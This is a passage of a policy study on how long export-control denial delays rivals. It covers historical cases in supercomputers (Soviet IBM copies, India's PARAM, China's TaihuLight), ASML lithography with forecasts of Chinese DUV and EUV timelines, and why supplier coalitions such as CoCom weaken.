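A buyer can also get past a threshold without waiting, by linking permitted machines into a cluster. Suppose a weapons laboratory wants 72,000 MTOPS and can buy computers rated at 24,000 without a licence. Machines in a cluster lose time dividing up the work and exchanging results, so assume the cluster delivers only a third of its combined rating. Each computer then contributes 8,000 MTOPS, and the laboratory needs nine computers instead of three. Linking them adds 10 to 30 percent to the cost.

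By 1999, engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary components, and GAO concluded that controls on single machines could not keep that much computing power from countries like China. But at best, clusters performed about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and some problems cannot be split into parts that run side by side. Officials at Los Alamos also warned that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. So for some work, a control threshold still delayed a rival or raised its costs.

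Buyers also had simpler methods, such as ordering a computer with one processor and three empty slots, then filling the slots later with processors that needed no licence. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, after Washington had refused to approve computers for nuclear work. American officials negotiated for two years before Russia agreed to move the machines to a civilian computing centre.

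Each time officials raised the threshold, they also gave up control over some military uses. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. President Clinton's report to Congress justifying that threshold covered only 22 of them. Officials had set the limit just above what manufacturers expected to mass-produce within six months. A threshold chosen this way can preserve a lead over a rival's best computers, but it cannot keep the rival from doing what last year's computers can do.

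### The Soviet Union copies IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes announced in 1964, rather than continue with its own competing designs. A compatible machine could run the large stock of existing Western software. The first copies appeared in about 1971, and Soviet-bloc factories were making them in useful numbers by the mid-1970s. IBM had announced the next generation, System/370, in 1970.

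*Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the historian Chris Miller, who argues that this strategy kept the Soviet Union behind because the technology had moved on by the time its engineers had copied a Western production line and equipped a factory. Copying therefore ended the hold time to steady production but did little to bring parity closer.

In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead over the Soviet Union in electronics of two to five years. His estimate covers the whole lead, so the delay caused by the controls was shorter if Soviet weaknesses explained any of it. Mountain also had an interest in crediting the controls.

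A later Pentagon estimate is hard to reconcile with Mountain's. It drew on documents from a Soviet source code-named Farewell, who had worked in the KGB department that collected Western technology. According to the Pentagon, Soviet acquisitions cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, the lead in 1978 was well above five years. But microelectronics is only one part of electronics, and the estimated lead depends heavily on which products an analyst compares.

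The CIA found that a lot of embargoed technology still reached the Soviet Union. In 1982 the agency's deputy director, John McMahon, said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 percent of its militarily significant Western technology through its intelligence services. By then about 1,000 KGB agents were collecting technology around the world, some 60 of them from the consulate near Silicon Valley. American and West German firms also contributed to the most advanced Soviet chip factory. The CIA concluded that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in putting integrated circuits into weapons.

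These findings suggest that the embargo was porous but still had an effect. If illicit purchases and theft closed about six years of the gap, a tighter embargo would have left the Soviet Union further behind. This is consistent with Hanson's judgement that CoCom probably delayed Soviet military progress.

The opposing view is that the Soviet economy could not make good use of what it obtained. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, yet the gap persisted. This is the closest thing to a test of the embargo, but it is a weak one, because Washington relaxed the rules without dropping them and, if the Pentagon was right, the gap in microelectronics did narrow.

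The way Soviet organisations handled computers is better evidence. A modern computing centre in 1985 needed hardware and software engineers, data analysts, trainers and technical managers, and a smuggled machine came with none of them. Factory managers had production quotas to meet, so installing unfamiliar equipment was risky for them. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state travel agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. The agencies often outbid one another. Galeev and Sastry still conclude that CoCom worked.

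The two views are compatible if the embargo affected the military and civilian sectors differently. The Soviet military had first claim on engineers and equipment, so it could use much of what the KGB collected. Denying it technology probably delayed its work. Civilian computing would have lagged even with free imports. It seems plausible that the embargo set military electronics back a few more years, but no available figure isolates that effect.

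### India's Cray and the PARAM

India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. American officials worried that India would use them to design nuclear weapons, or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. After a year of deadlock, the two governments reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* in The Christian Science Monitor.

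India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24, which had two processors. In October 1987 it settled for a less sophisticated system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. This was the X-MP/14, with one processor of the same type. The next month, a minister told India's upper house that the smaller machine met the country's needs, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). Each X-MP processor had a peak speed of roughly 200 megaflops, or 200 million arithmetic operations a second.

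A second Cray, built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore at a price of $10 million, never arrived. American officials argued for two years about how to prevent military use, and India withdrew in December 1992. By then the design was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer. The United States had not formally refused the sale, but the delay had the same effect because computers become outdated so quickly. Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* reprints a 1993 Washington Post article about the affair.

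Meanwhile India had built its own supercomputer. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with about $12 million for three years. The centre's engineers linked many slow processors in a machine called PARAM, instead of trying to build one very fast processor as Cray had. They had a prototype with 64 processors in 1990 and delivered the full version, with 256, in August 1991.

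PARAM had a theoretical peak of about 1,000 megaflops, five times that of the X-MP/14. In real applications it reached 100 to 200 megaflops, according to Patnaik in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*. That is about the peak speed of one X-MP processor, though the Cray also ran below its peak on real work. The Post article said the latest PARAM of 1993 was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, which is plausible only as a comparison of theoretical peaks.

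PARAM was cheap, though, at $350,000. It had 14 buyers by March 1993, including universities in Britain, Canada and Germany. C-DAC had sold 30 by 1996, four of them abroad, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*.

India could do this because the embargo covered the finished computer but not its parts. Geospatial World notes that PARAM's processors were British and outside the American embargo. Patnaik says that only the chips came from abroad and that C-DAC developed the rest. India therefore ended its dependence on Cray for this class of machine without learning to make processors.

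Gary Milhollin, who ran an American group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said that India's need to build its own computer vindicated the policy, since being able to make a pistol does not entitle anyone to buy an assault rifle. Lisa Kjaer of Cray complained that Washington had created a competitor. Both may be right, because Milhollin was concerned with the computing power India could use and Kjaer with its ability to make computers. Indian scientists had to do without a second Cray for years. But the delays over the first were one of the main reasons for founding C-DAC, so the policy probably led India to build its own supercomputer sooner.

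### Intel's processors and the Sunway TaihuLight

In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world. American officials believed that the Chinese supercomputing centres involved were doing nuclear weapons work. In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which used only Chinese processors and replaced Tianhe-2 as the world's fastest computer. It reached 93 petaflops (93 quadrillion calculations a second) on the standard speed test, compared with 34 for Tianhe-2.

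Chinese engineers had been developing the line of processors used in TaihuLight for roughly nine years when the United States turned Intel down. The first chip in the line appeared in about 2006, and an earlier generation than TaihuLight's SW26010 powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. So although TaihuLight appeared a year after the refusal, it does not show that a country can replace a foreign processor in a year.

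The Tianhe-2 upgrade is a better measure of the refusal's effect. China's National University of Defense Technology had planned to finish it in 2015 but had to design its own accelerator chip, and the upgraded machine was running by 2018, about three years late. Some Intel chips still reached China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the same university evaded the ban to obtain Xeon processors for supercomputers, and that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory bought versions of such chips that were openly sold on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

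TaihuLight was also less impressive on a second benchmark, which depends more than the standard test does on moving data between memory and processor. It scored about 0.37 petaflops in 2016, while the older Tianhe-2 scored 0.58.

### One machine or an industry

A government that wants one very fast computer can assign its best engineers to it, pay far more than the market price for each chip and have programmers rewrite the most important software. A computer industry has to make thousands of machines that run customers' existing programs, sell them at a price customers will pay, and repair them. When TaihuLight took first place, Chinese banks and internet companies were still buying servers with Intel processors.

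The Soviet Union built an industry that supplied many users with copies of IBM machines, but it never matched IBM's newest models. India sold dozens of its PARAM supercomputers but depended on imported chips. In 1998 GAO still believed that the high-performance computers developed in Russia, China and India had limited capabilities (*Export Controls*).

The count in the table starts in 1964 for the Soviet Union, when IBM announced the System/360; in 1987 for India, when Washington ruled out the sale of the X-MP/24; and in 2015 for China. The Soviet case is unfinished because the country dissolved in 1991 before reaching parity.

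| Rival and technology | Finish line | Year | Years from start of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, System/360 type | First success | about 1971 | about 7 |
| Soviet Union, System/360 type | Steady production | mid-1970s | about 10 |
| Soviet Union, computers generally | Parity | not reached by 1991 | at least 27 |
| India, X-MP class, with imported chips | First success | 1991 | 4 |
| India, X-MP class, with imported chips | Steady production | about 1993 | about 6 |
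| India, supercomputers generally | Parity | not reached by 1998 | at least 11 |
| China, TaihuLight | First success, and parity on the standard speed test | 2016 | 1, after about 9 years of earlier processor work |
| China, Tianhe-2 upgrade | First success | by 2018 | about 3 |
| China, processors for ordinary servers | Steady production | after 2018 | more than 3 |

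## Lithography: a single supplier of a production tool

Chipmakers need lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the most advanced type, and US and Dutch export controls have kept all of those machines out of China. China's jet engine makers, by contrast, continued to import their most complex machine tools from Germany, Japan and Italy.

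### How the machines print a chip

A chipmaker starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. The lithography machine shines light onto a mask, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a smaller image of the pattern onto the wafer. Developing the photoresist uncovers parts of the surface, and other machines then etch those parts away or add material to them. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

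The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

feature size = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide an angle of light the optics collect. The factor k depends on the rest of the process and is about 0.3 at best in a working factory.

Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use krypton fluoride (KrF) lasers with a wavelength of 248 nanometres, and newer ones use argon fluoride (ArF) lasers at 193. Immersion DUV machines add a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture of an ArF machine from about 0.93 to 1.35 and shrinks the smallest feature it can print from about 62 nanometres to 43. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so an EUV machine can print features of about 12 nanometres even with a numerical aperture of 0.33.

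Chipmakers can print finer patterns with immersion machines through multipatterning, in which they split a dense pattern between several exposures of the same layer. This is how they reach the "7 nm" generation without EUV. (The name doesn't match any particular dimension on the chip.) Every extra exposure takes time and is another chance to misalign the pattern, so the factory gets fewer working chips from each machine.

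### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A powerful laser makes the light by hitting tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a hot plasma that emits EUV light. The mirrors consist of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and the best reflect only about 70 percent of the light. After ten mirrors, less than 3 percent is left (0.7 to the tenth power). A machine with a weak source therefore prints wafers too slowly to be worth running, and ASML's production machines needed a source of about 250 watts.

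The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* describes the supply network behind these machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. A subsidiary of the German company Carl Zeiss makes the optics. It works only for ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. In 2013, ASML bought Cymer, the American company that made its light source. A would-be competitor would therefore have to replace the suppliers as well as ASML.

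It would also need chipmakers willing to spend years on an unfinished machine. Commercial development of EUV began in 1997 with an American consortium, EUV LLC, which ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines from 2006 to 2008 and a full prototype in 2010. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC first used EUV in commercial production in 2019. Both companies, along with Intel, had invested in ASML to keep the work going. TSMC's head of EUV described ASML and TSMC as "one team", because finding the machines' faults required wafers from a real factory. The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon also tried to develop EUV machines but never commercialized them.

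ASML has one competitor in immersion DUV lithography, Nikon. In 2024, ASML had 98.7 percent of the market and Nikon had the other 1.3 percent, which gives a Herfindahl–Hirschman score of about 9,740, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly.

### The restrictions since 2019

The denial of EUV machines to China began in 2019, when the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of one. DUV sales continued, and China imported about 180 machines between 2021 and 2024, rushing some orders as governments tightened the rules. ASML has needed a Dutch licence to export its newer immersion models since September 2023 and two older models since September 2024. One of the older two, the NXT:1980Di, can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, and Chinese factories that don't make the most advanced chips can still buy it.

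The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close most of this gap. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026, according to his office's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware in *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. American allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that depend on American technology. ASML could hardly avoid those rules, because its light sources come from Cymer in California.

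The bill had not become law by 5 December 2026, but it was close. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, calls Scott the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, reports that congressional leaders want a final vote before the holiday recess.

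Negotiators had by then softened the rule on servicing. An earlier version banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, while the new version would let it do so with American permission. Lithography machines need constant maintenance and spare parts, and a country that keeps all 180 of its imported machines can still lose much of their output without them.

The Dutch government opposes the bill, and five other EU countries backed its position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales. The investment bank JPMorgan, cited by 葉, estimates that the bill would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent.

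### A forecast from ASML's own history

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's record to estimate when China will make such machines itself. It forecasts when Chinese immersion machines capable of 7 nm production will enter large-scale commercial use, and when Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm production will do so. A machine that only prints a few working chips in a laboratory doesn't count.

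The first method measures how long the whole industry took to develop a technology and adds that time to the year China started. EUV took 23 years, from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 to TSMC's first 5 nm production in 2020. China's start could be 2015, when the industrial plan *Made in China 2025* made EUV a goal, or 2021, when Huawei took a central role after losing access to TSMC. Adding 23 years gives 2038 or 2044.

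For immersion DUV, the endpoint is TSMC's first 7 nm production in 2018. Nikon delivered the first DUV machine for research in 1988, 30 years earlier. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long China's leading lithography company, was founded in 2002, and 30 years after that is 2032. Counting instead from ASML's first KrF machine, shipped in 1991, gives an interval of 27 years. SMEE's first KrF machine dates from 2011, and 27 years after that is 2038.

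The second method is to match China's best machine to an old ASML model and assume that China will need as long as ASML did to advance from that point. The AI Futures Project judged that a Chinese immersion prototype of 2025, designed for 28 nm chips, was about equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML had a machine capable of 7 nm 8 years later, and TSMC was using such machines in production after 11 years. For EUV, the project compared a Chinese prototype of 2025 with ASML's demonstration machines. Production at 5 nm came 12 years after the 2008 demonstration machines and 14 years after the 2006 ones.

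| Technology | Method | ASML or industry interval | Chinese start | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry's development time | 1988–2018, 30 years | 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry's development time | 1991–2018, 27 years | 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Matching machines | 2007–2015, 8 years | 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Matching machines | 2007–2018, 11 years | 2025 | 2036 |
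| EUV, 5 nm | Industry's development time | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2015 | 2038 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry's development time | 1997–2020, 23 years | 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Matching machines | 2008–2020, 12 years | 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Matching machines | 2006–2020, 14 years | 2025 | 2039 |

The AI Futures Project concludes that a forecast should start from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who expects either to arrive in the 2020s needs strong reasons. If steady EUV production begins between 2037 and 2044, denial will have held for 18 to 25 years, counted from 2019.

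### What one company's history can support

The ranges in the table understate the uncertainty. They cover different start and end dates, but every row assumes that China will move at ASML's pace, and we can't tell from one company how much that pace varies. The two methods also share most of their data, so their agreement adds little confidence.

ASML's pace may not be typical, because ASML is the company that succeeded. Canon and Nikon, which had long experience building lithography machines, never got EUV into production, and including them as unfinished cases would make the expected time longer. But ASML was also first and had to find out which approaches work, so a later entrant might need less time.

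SMEE's record allows a rough test of the assumption for DUV. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 13 years after its first KrF machine. At the same pace, China would have followed SMEE's 2011 KrF machine with an immersion machine in 2024. Chinese chipmakers were reportedly testing one in 2025, so the pace was about right. Counting from 1988 for the industry and 2002 for SMEE predicts an immersion machine in 2018, which fits much less well. The earliest date in the table, 2032, uses those same starting points and is therefore the least convincing. The AI Futures Project concedes that SMEE began in 2002 with much less than ASML had inherited from its parent company, Philips.

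Other forecasts are hard to compare because they use different endpoints. ASML's chief executive gave a gap rather than a date, suggesting in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction may not be much more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's. ASML's own EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so China could meet Patel's prediction in 2030 and still be a decade from production.

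Surveys and crowd forecasts have the same problem. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, a milestone closer to parity than to steady production. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might qualify. The AI Futures Project considers the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd forecasts useful but just as sensitive to wording.

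### Could China be faster than ASML?

China can skip some of ASML's mistakes. ASML tried to make EUV light from liquid xenon before it turned to tin, and it is now public knowledge that tin works. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and a former employee took secrets to China. The earlier cases suggest such information will save less time than one might expect. Pakistan had the drawings of a European centrifuge and China had years of access to foreign jet engines, but both still had to learn for themselves how to manufacture the machines.

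Experienced people may help more. The CSET experts rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. People in the Chinese government's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, did much to turn SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, into a serious competitor. ASML limits which employees can work on EUV, but it can't easily enforce a contract against someone who has moved to China.

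Chinese engineers can also work with foreign parts while domestic suppliers catch up. They have bought second-hand components through intermediaries and taken others out of old ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble parts, and receive bonuses when they succeed. Such parts are good enough for a prototype, but a factory needs a steady supply that no foreign government can cut off. China's domestic suppliers are well behind. The German companies Zeiss and Trumpf already led the world in optics and lasers, respectively, before they worked on EUV, while many of the Chinese suppliers grew out of universities. Even for DUV, Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of the photoresist market. A Chinese EUV machine that used Japanese photoresist would still depend on a supply that Japan could cut off.

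Whether chipmakers will use Chinese machines may matter most. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm ArF machine in 2011 and has hardly sold any. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to run such a machine in its factory. As long as chipmakers can buy from ASML, they have good reason to, because a worse machine ruins more wafers. The Chinese toolmaker then never gets the factory data it needs to improve.

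Export controls have changed this calculation. SMIC can't expand its most advanced production without more immersion machines, and it can't count on ASML to supply them. Chinese makers of etching and thin-film deposition tools sold far more once foreign supplies became uncertain. The government can also press chipmakers to test domestic machines. But SMIC has less experience than TSMC had, and its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused a bad wafer. Controls on other tools make this harder still, because a factory can't properly test a 5 nm lithography machine unless it can reliably etch 5 nm chips.

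Money is unlikely to constrain China's effort to build its own lithography machines. The third phase of its national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. ASML's suppliers had to invest without knowing whether EUV would ever be profitable, and early demand was tens of machines a year. AI could push Chinese demand above 100 a year.

Two possibilities have no counterpart in ASML's history. One is a different way of making EUV light. A project at Tsinghua University wants to use a particle accelerator and has reportedly received funding for a test site, but producing the light is a long way from printing chips with it. The other is AI, which can write the machines' control software, improve simulations and get more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project thinks physical experiments will still limit much of the work. No rival in the earlier cases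 had help from AI, so we can't estimate from the historical record how many years it might save.

### Progress since the forecast

In July 2026, a month after the forecast, China began producing immersion DUV machines. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. The company has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, the Huawei-linked company behind the 2025 prototype, and planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, DIGITIMES reported in *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) that Aishengna had already delivered the first five and that chip factories were testing them.

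Immersion DUV has therefore reached first success but not steady production, even though the factory has started work. The machines still need testing, and Reuters' source considers them far from equal to ASML's. JPMorgan's analysts point out that building a handful of machines is different from building machines that can print thousands of wafers with good yield and accurate alignment. The volume is also small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130. Even the 20 planned for 2027 would be less than half the DUV machines China imported in an average year between 2021 and 2024.

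The news changes the forecast for 7 nm immersion production only slightly, and whether the date moves earlier or later depends on how good the machine is. Yuliangsheng had aimed for mass production in 2027, so the start came about a year early. The AI Futures Project had expected the 2027 machine to resemble one that ASML shipped in 2009. If the 2026 machine is already that good, the matching method gives 2035 for commercial 7 nm production, a year earlier than the previous forecast. The date becomes 2037 if the machine only equals ASML's machines of 2007, and 2040 if it resembles ASML's first immersion machine, from 2004. Results from the chip factories would be better evidence of the machine's quality than any announcement.

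The evidence on EUV is much weaker. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project with heavy involvement from Huawei had built a prototype EUV machine. It could produce some EUV light but had made no working chips, and it contained parts from ASML's machines and suppliers and from Canon and Nikon. This falls short of first success, because the machine can't yet print chips and much of it was not China's own. Comparing it with ASML's demonstration machines also seems generous to the prototype, because research centres used those machines to print test patterns on wafers. If the Chinese prototype is at an earlier stage, the matching method should give a date after 2039.

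In October 2026 a start-up in Shanghai, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. The company says 90 percent of the components are Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that mass production is three to five years away and that power and long-term stability remain major problems. The source has about 6 percent of the power that ASML needed for production, and it is only one component, so it crosses none of the three finish lines. Still, it suggests that China is replacing some of the foreign parts that the 2025 prototype relied on.

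Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States and its allies that the restrictions are pointless. Ahn also recalls that an earlier Chinese ArF machine attracted much attention, but years later there was still no news of its use in mass production. Public reports could also understate China's progress, since the people running a secret project would want to hide its best results.

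### Did denial slow China's toolmakers?

Denial clearly kept China from using EUV machines, but it is much less clear that it delayed China's ability to build them. In the 17 years between SMEE's founding and the EUV ban, Chinese chipmakers could buy most of what they wanted from ASML, and SMEE's only notable success with DUV was a KrF machine that earned about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest. Yuliangsheng was reportedly founded in 2022, and it had an immersion machine in a chip factory three years later. As with airliner engines, being able to import good machines seems to have removed the reason to build them.

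So the restrictions may well have sped up China's development of immersion DUV machines. State money and Huawei's engineers also explain part of the faster progress, but the restrictions are a large part of why Huawei and the state made lithography a priority. The effect on EUV is harder to judge. Without the ban, Chinese engineers would have had whole EUV machines to study, and SMIC would have had years of practice with them. But SMIC would also have had little reason to help a Chinese company develop a worse machine.

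In the table, EUV denial starts in 2019 and immersion DUV denial starts in 2023, when the Dutch licensing rules began. The DUV denial is partial, because ASML can still sell China some immersion machines.

| Technology | Finish line | Year | Years from start of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 28 nm | First success | 2025 or 2026 | 2 or 3 |
| Immersion DUV, 28 nm | Steady production | not reached by December 2026 | at least 3 |
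| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Steady production | not reached; forecast 2032–2038 | at least 3; forecast 9–15 |
| EUV | First success | not reached by December 2026 | at least 7 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Steady production | not reached; forecast 2037–2044 | at least 7; forecast 18–25 |
| Lithography generally | Parity with ASML | not reached by December 2026 | at least 7 |

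## Why supplier coalitions weaken

China can get an EUV machine by building one or by finding a seller. A chokepoint can therefore fail because a supplier sells, even when all the suppliers would be better off refusing.

Suppose companies in two allied countries, A and B, are the only makers of a machine that a rival wants for its navy. If only one country sells, it makes $100 million in profit. If both sell, they split that profit equally. Once the rival has the machine, each ally must spend $70 million on new defences, whoever sold it. The table shows what each ally gains or loses, in millions of dollars.

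| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A 0, B 0 | A −70, B +30 |
| A sells | A +30, B −70 | A −20, B −20 |

If B refuses to sell, A gains 30 by selling. If B sells, A loses 20 by selling too and 70 by refusing. Either way, A does better by selling, and the same is true of B. Both therefore sell and lose 20 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

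A greater shared threat makes refusal easier. If the new defences cost each ally $120 million, a lone seller would lose $20 million overall, so neither would want to sell first. But an ally that suspected the other of selling would still sell, because that would cut its own loss from $120 million to $70 million. Penalties reduce the need for trust. If defences cost each ally $70 million, as before, a fine of more than $30 million deters either ally from selling first, and a fine of more than $50 million deters it even if the other sells. A reward of the same size for refusing would work equally well.

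The number of suppliers matters too. If each supplier has a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is about 90 percent with two suppliers but only 42 percent with seventeen, the number of CoCom's members. CoCom's actual odds were better, because only a few members could make any given machine.

CoCom had no penalties for members that broke its rules, and each government decided whether to submit a sale for approval. Wrubel (1989) gives an example in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government first refused, then asked CoCom for an exception because similar presses were available from France. French exporters had already shipped such presses to the Soviet Union without asking CoCom. But France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the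 American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

### Lind and Mastanduno on CoCom and China

CoCom lasted 45 years despite these incentives. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, argues that CoCom weakened because its lists grew, goods leaked out and the allies quarrelled.

In the 1960s the members agreed on a narrow embargo, which worked reasonably well. In the late 1970s the Pentagon drew up a much wider list covering 15 broad areas of technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington urged its allies to restrict even ordinary personal computers. Lind and Mastanduno give several reasons for this expansion. Most advanced technology has both civilian and military uses. Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct unrelated to technology, such as the trial of a dissident. Officials feared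 criticism from Congress if an export they had approved later helped the Soviet army, as happened with trucks from a factory that used Western equipment.

According to Wrubel, the American list had 214 categories by the late 1980s, and only 124 of them matched CoCom's. The allies lose more trade under a longer list, often in goods whose restriction adds little to their security, so they have more reason to sell.

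Some of the leakage was legal, because members could ask for exceptions, and during the détente of the 1970s they received thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. As Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did the same.

The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. European governments were backing a pipeline project with the Soviet Union when the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviets and applied them to European companies too. Those governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

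Lind and Mastanduno expect a coalition against China to have more trouble than CoCom did. The Soviet army threatened most of CoCom's members directly, while China poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands or Germany. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10 percent of the members' total trade, but China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China is also much better than the Soviet Union was at absorbing foreign technology. CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. Chinese companies have used the gaps between American and allied announcements to stockpile chips and lithography machines.

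The best reply is that today's crucial suppliers are fewer and that Washington has a strong way to punish them. Its foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, extends American export controls to foreign-made goods that use American technology. Emily Kilcrease, an analyst whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that virtually no chip can be made anywhere without American tools or design software. In December 2024 the Biden administration widened the rule so that a single American chip in a foreign chipmaking tool can bring the tool under American control. The rule works like the fine in the example, and a company that lost access to American parts could lose far more than one sale.

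The record supports this reply for EUV machines. None has reached China, and the Dutch government doesn't have to worry that a competitor will take ASML's business. Lind and Mastanduno's pessimism fits smaller and more common goods better. Journalists have reported that smugglers took $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips to China, and a chip is much easier to hide than a lithography machine. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno says the controls are worth the effort if the list of controlled goods stays short.

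### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

CoCom's most notorious breach began when John Walker's ring of American spies, which sold US Navy secrets to the KGB, warned Moscow that US forces could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet officials then looked in the West for machines that could cut quieter propellers.

In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, half owned by the electronics maker Toshiba. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. In April 1981 it agreed to supply four milling machines for $17.4 million. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes them as two storeys high and able to shape propellers 30 feet across. They could move along nine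 axes at once, which let them cut the blades' curved surfaces very smoothly. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them and software for designing propellers.

CoCom barred the sale of machines with three or more such axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that its machines had only two and would go to an electricity company in Leningrad. They went instead to a shipyard in the city, which had two of them installed by December 1983. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four more machines with five axes each for $10.7 million in 1983, and the shipyard was using them by late 1984.

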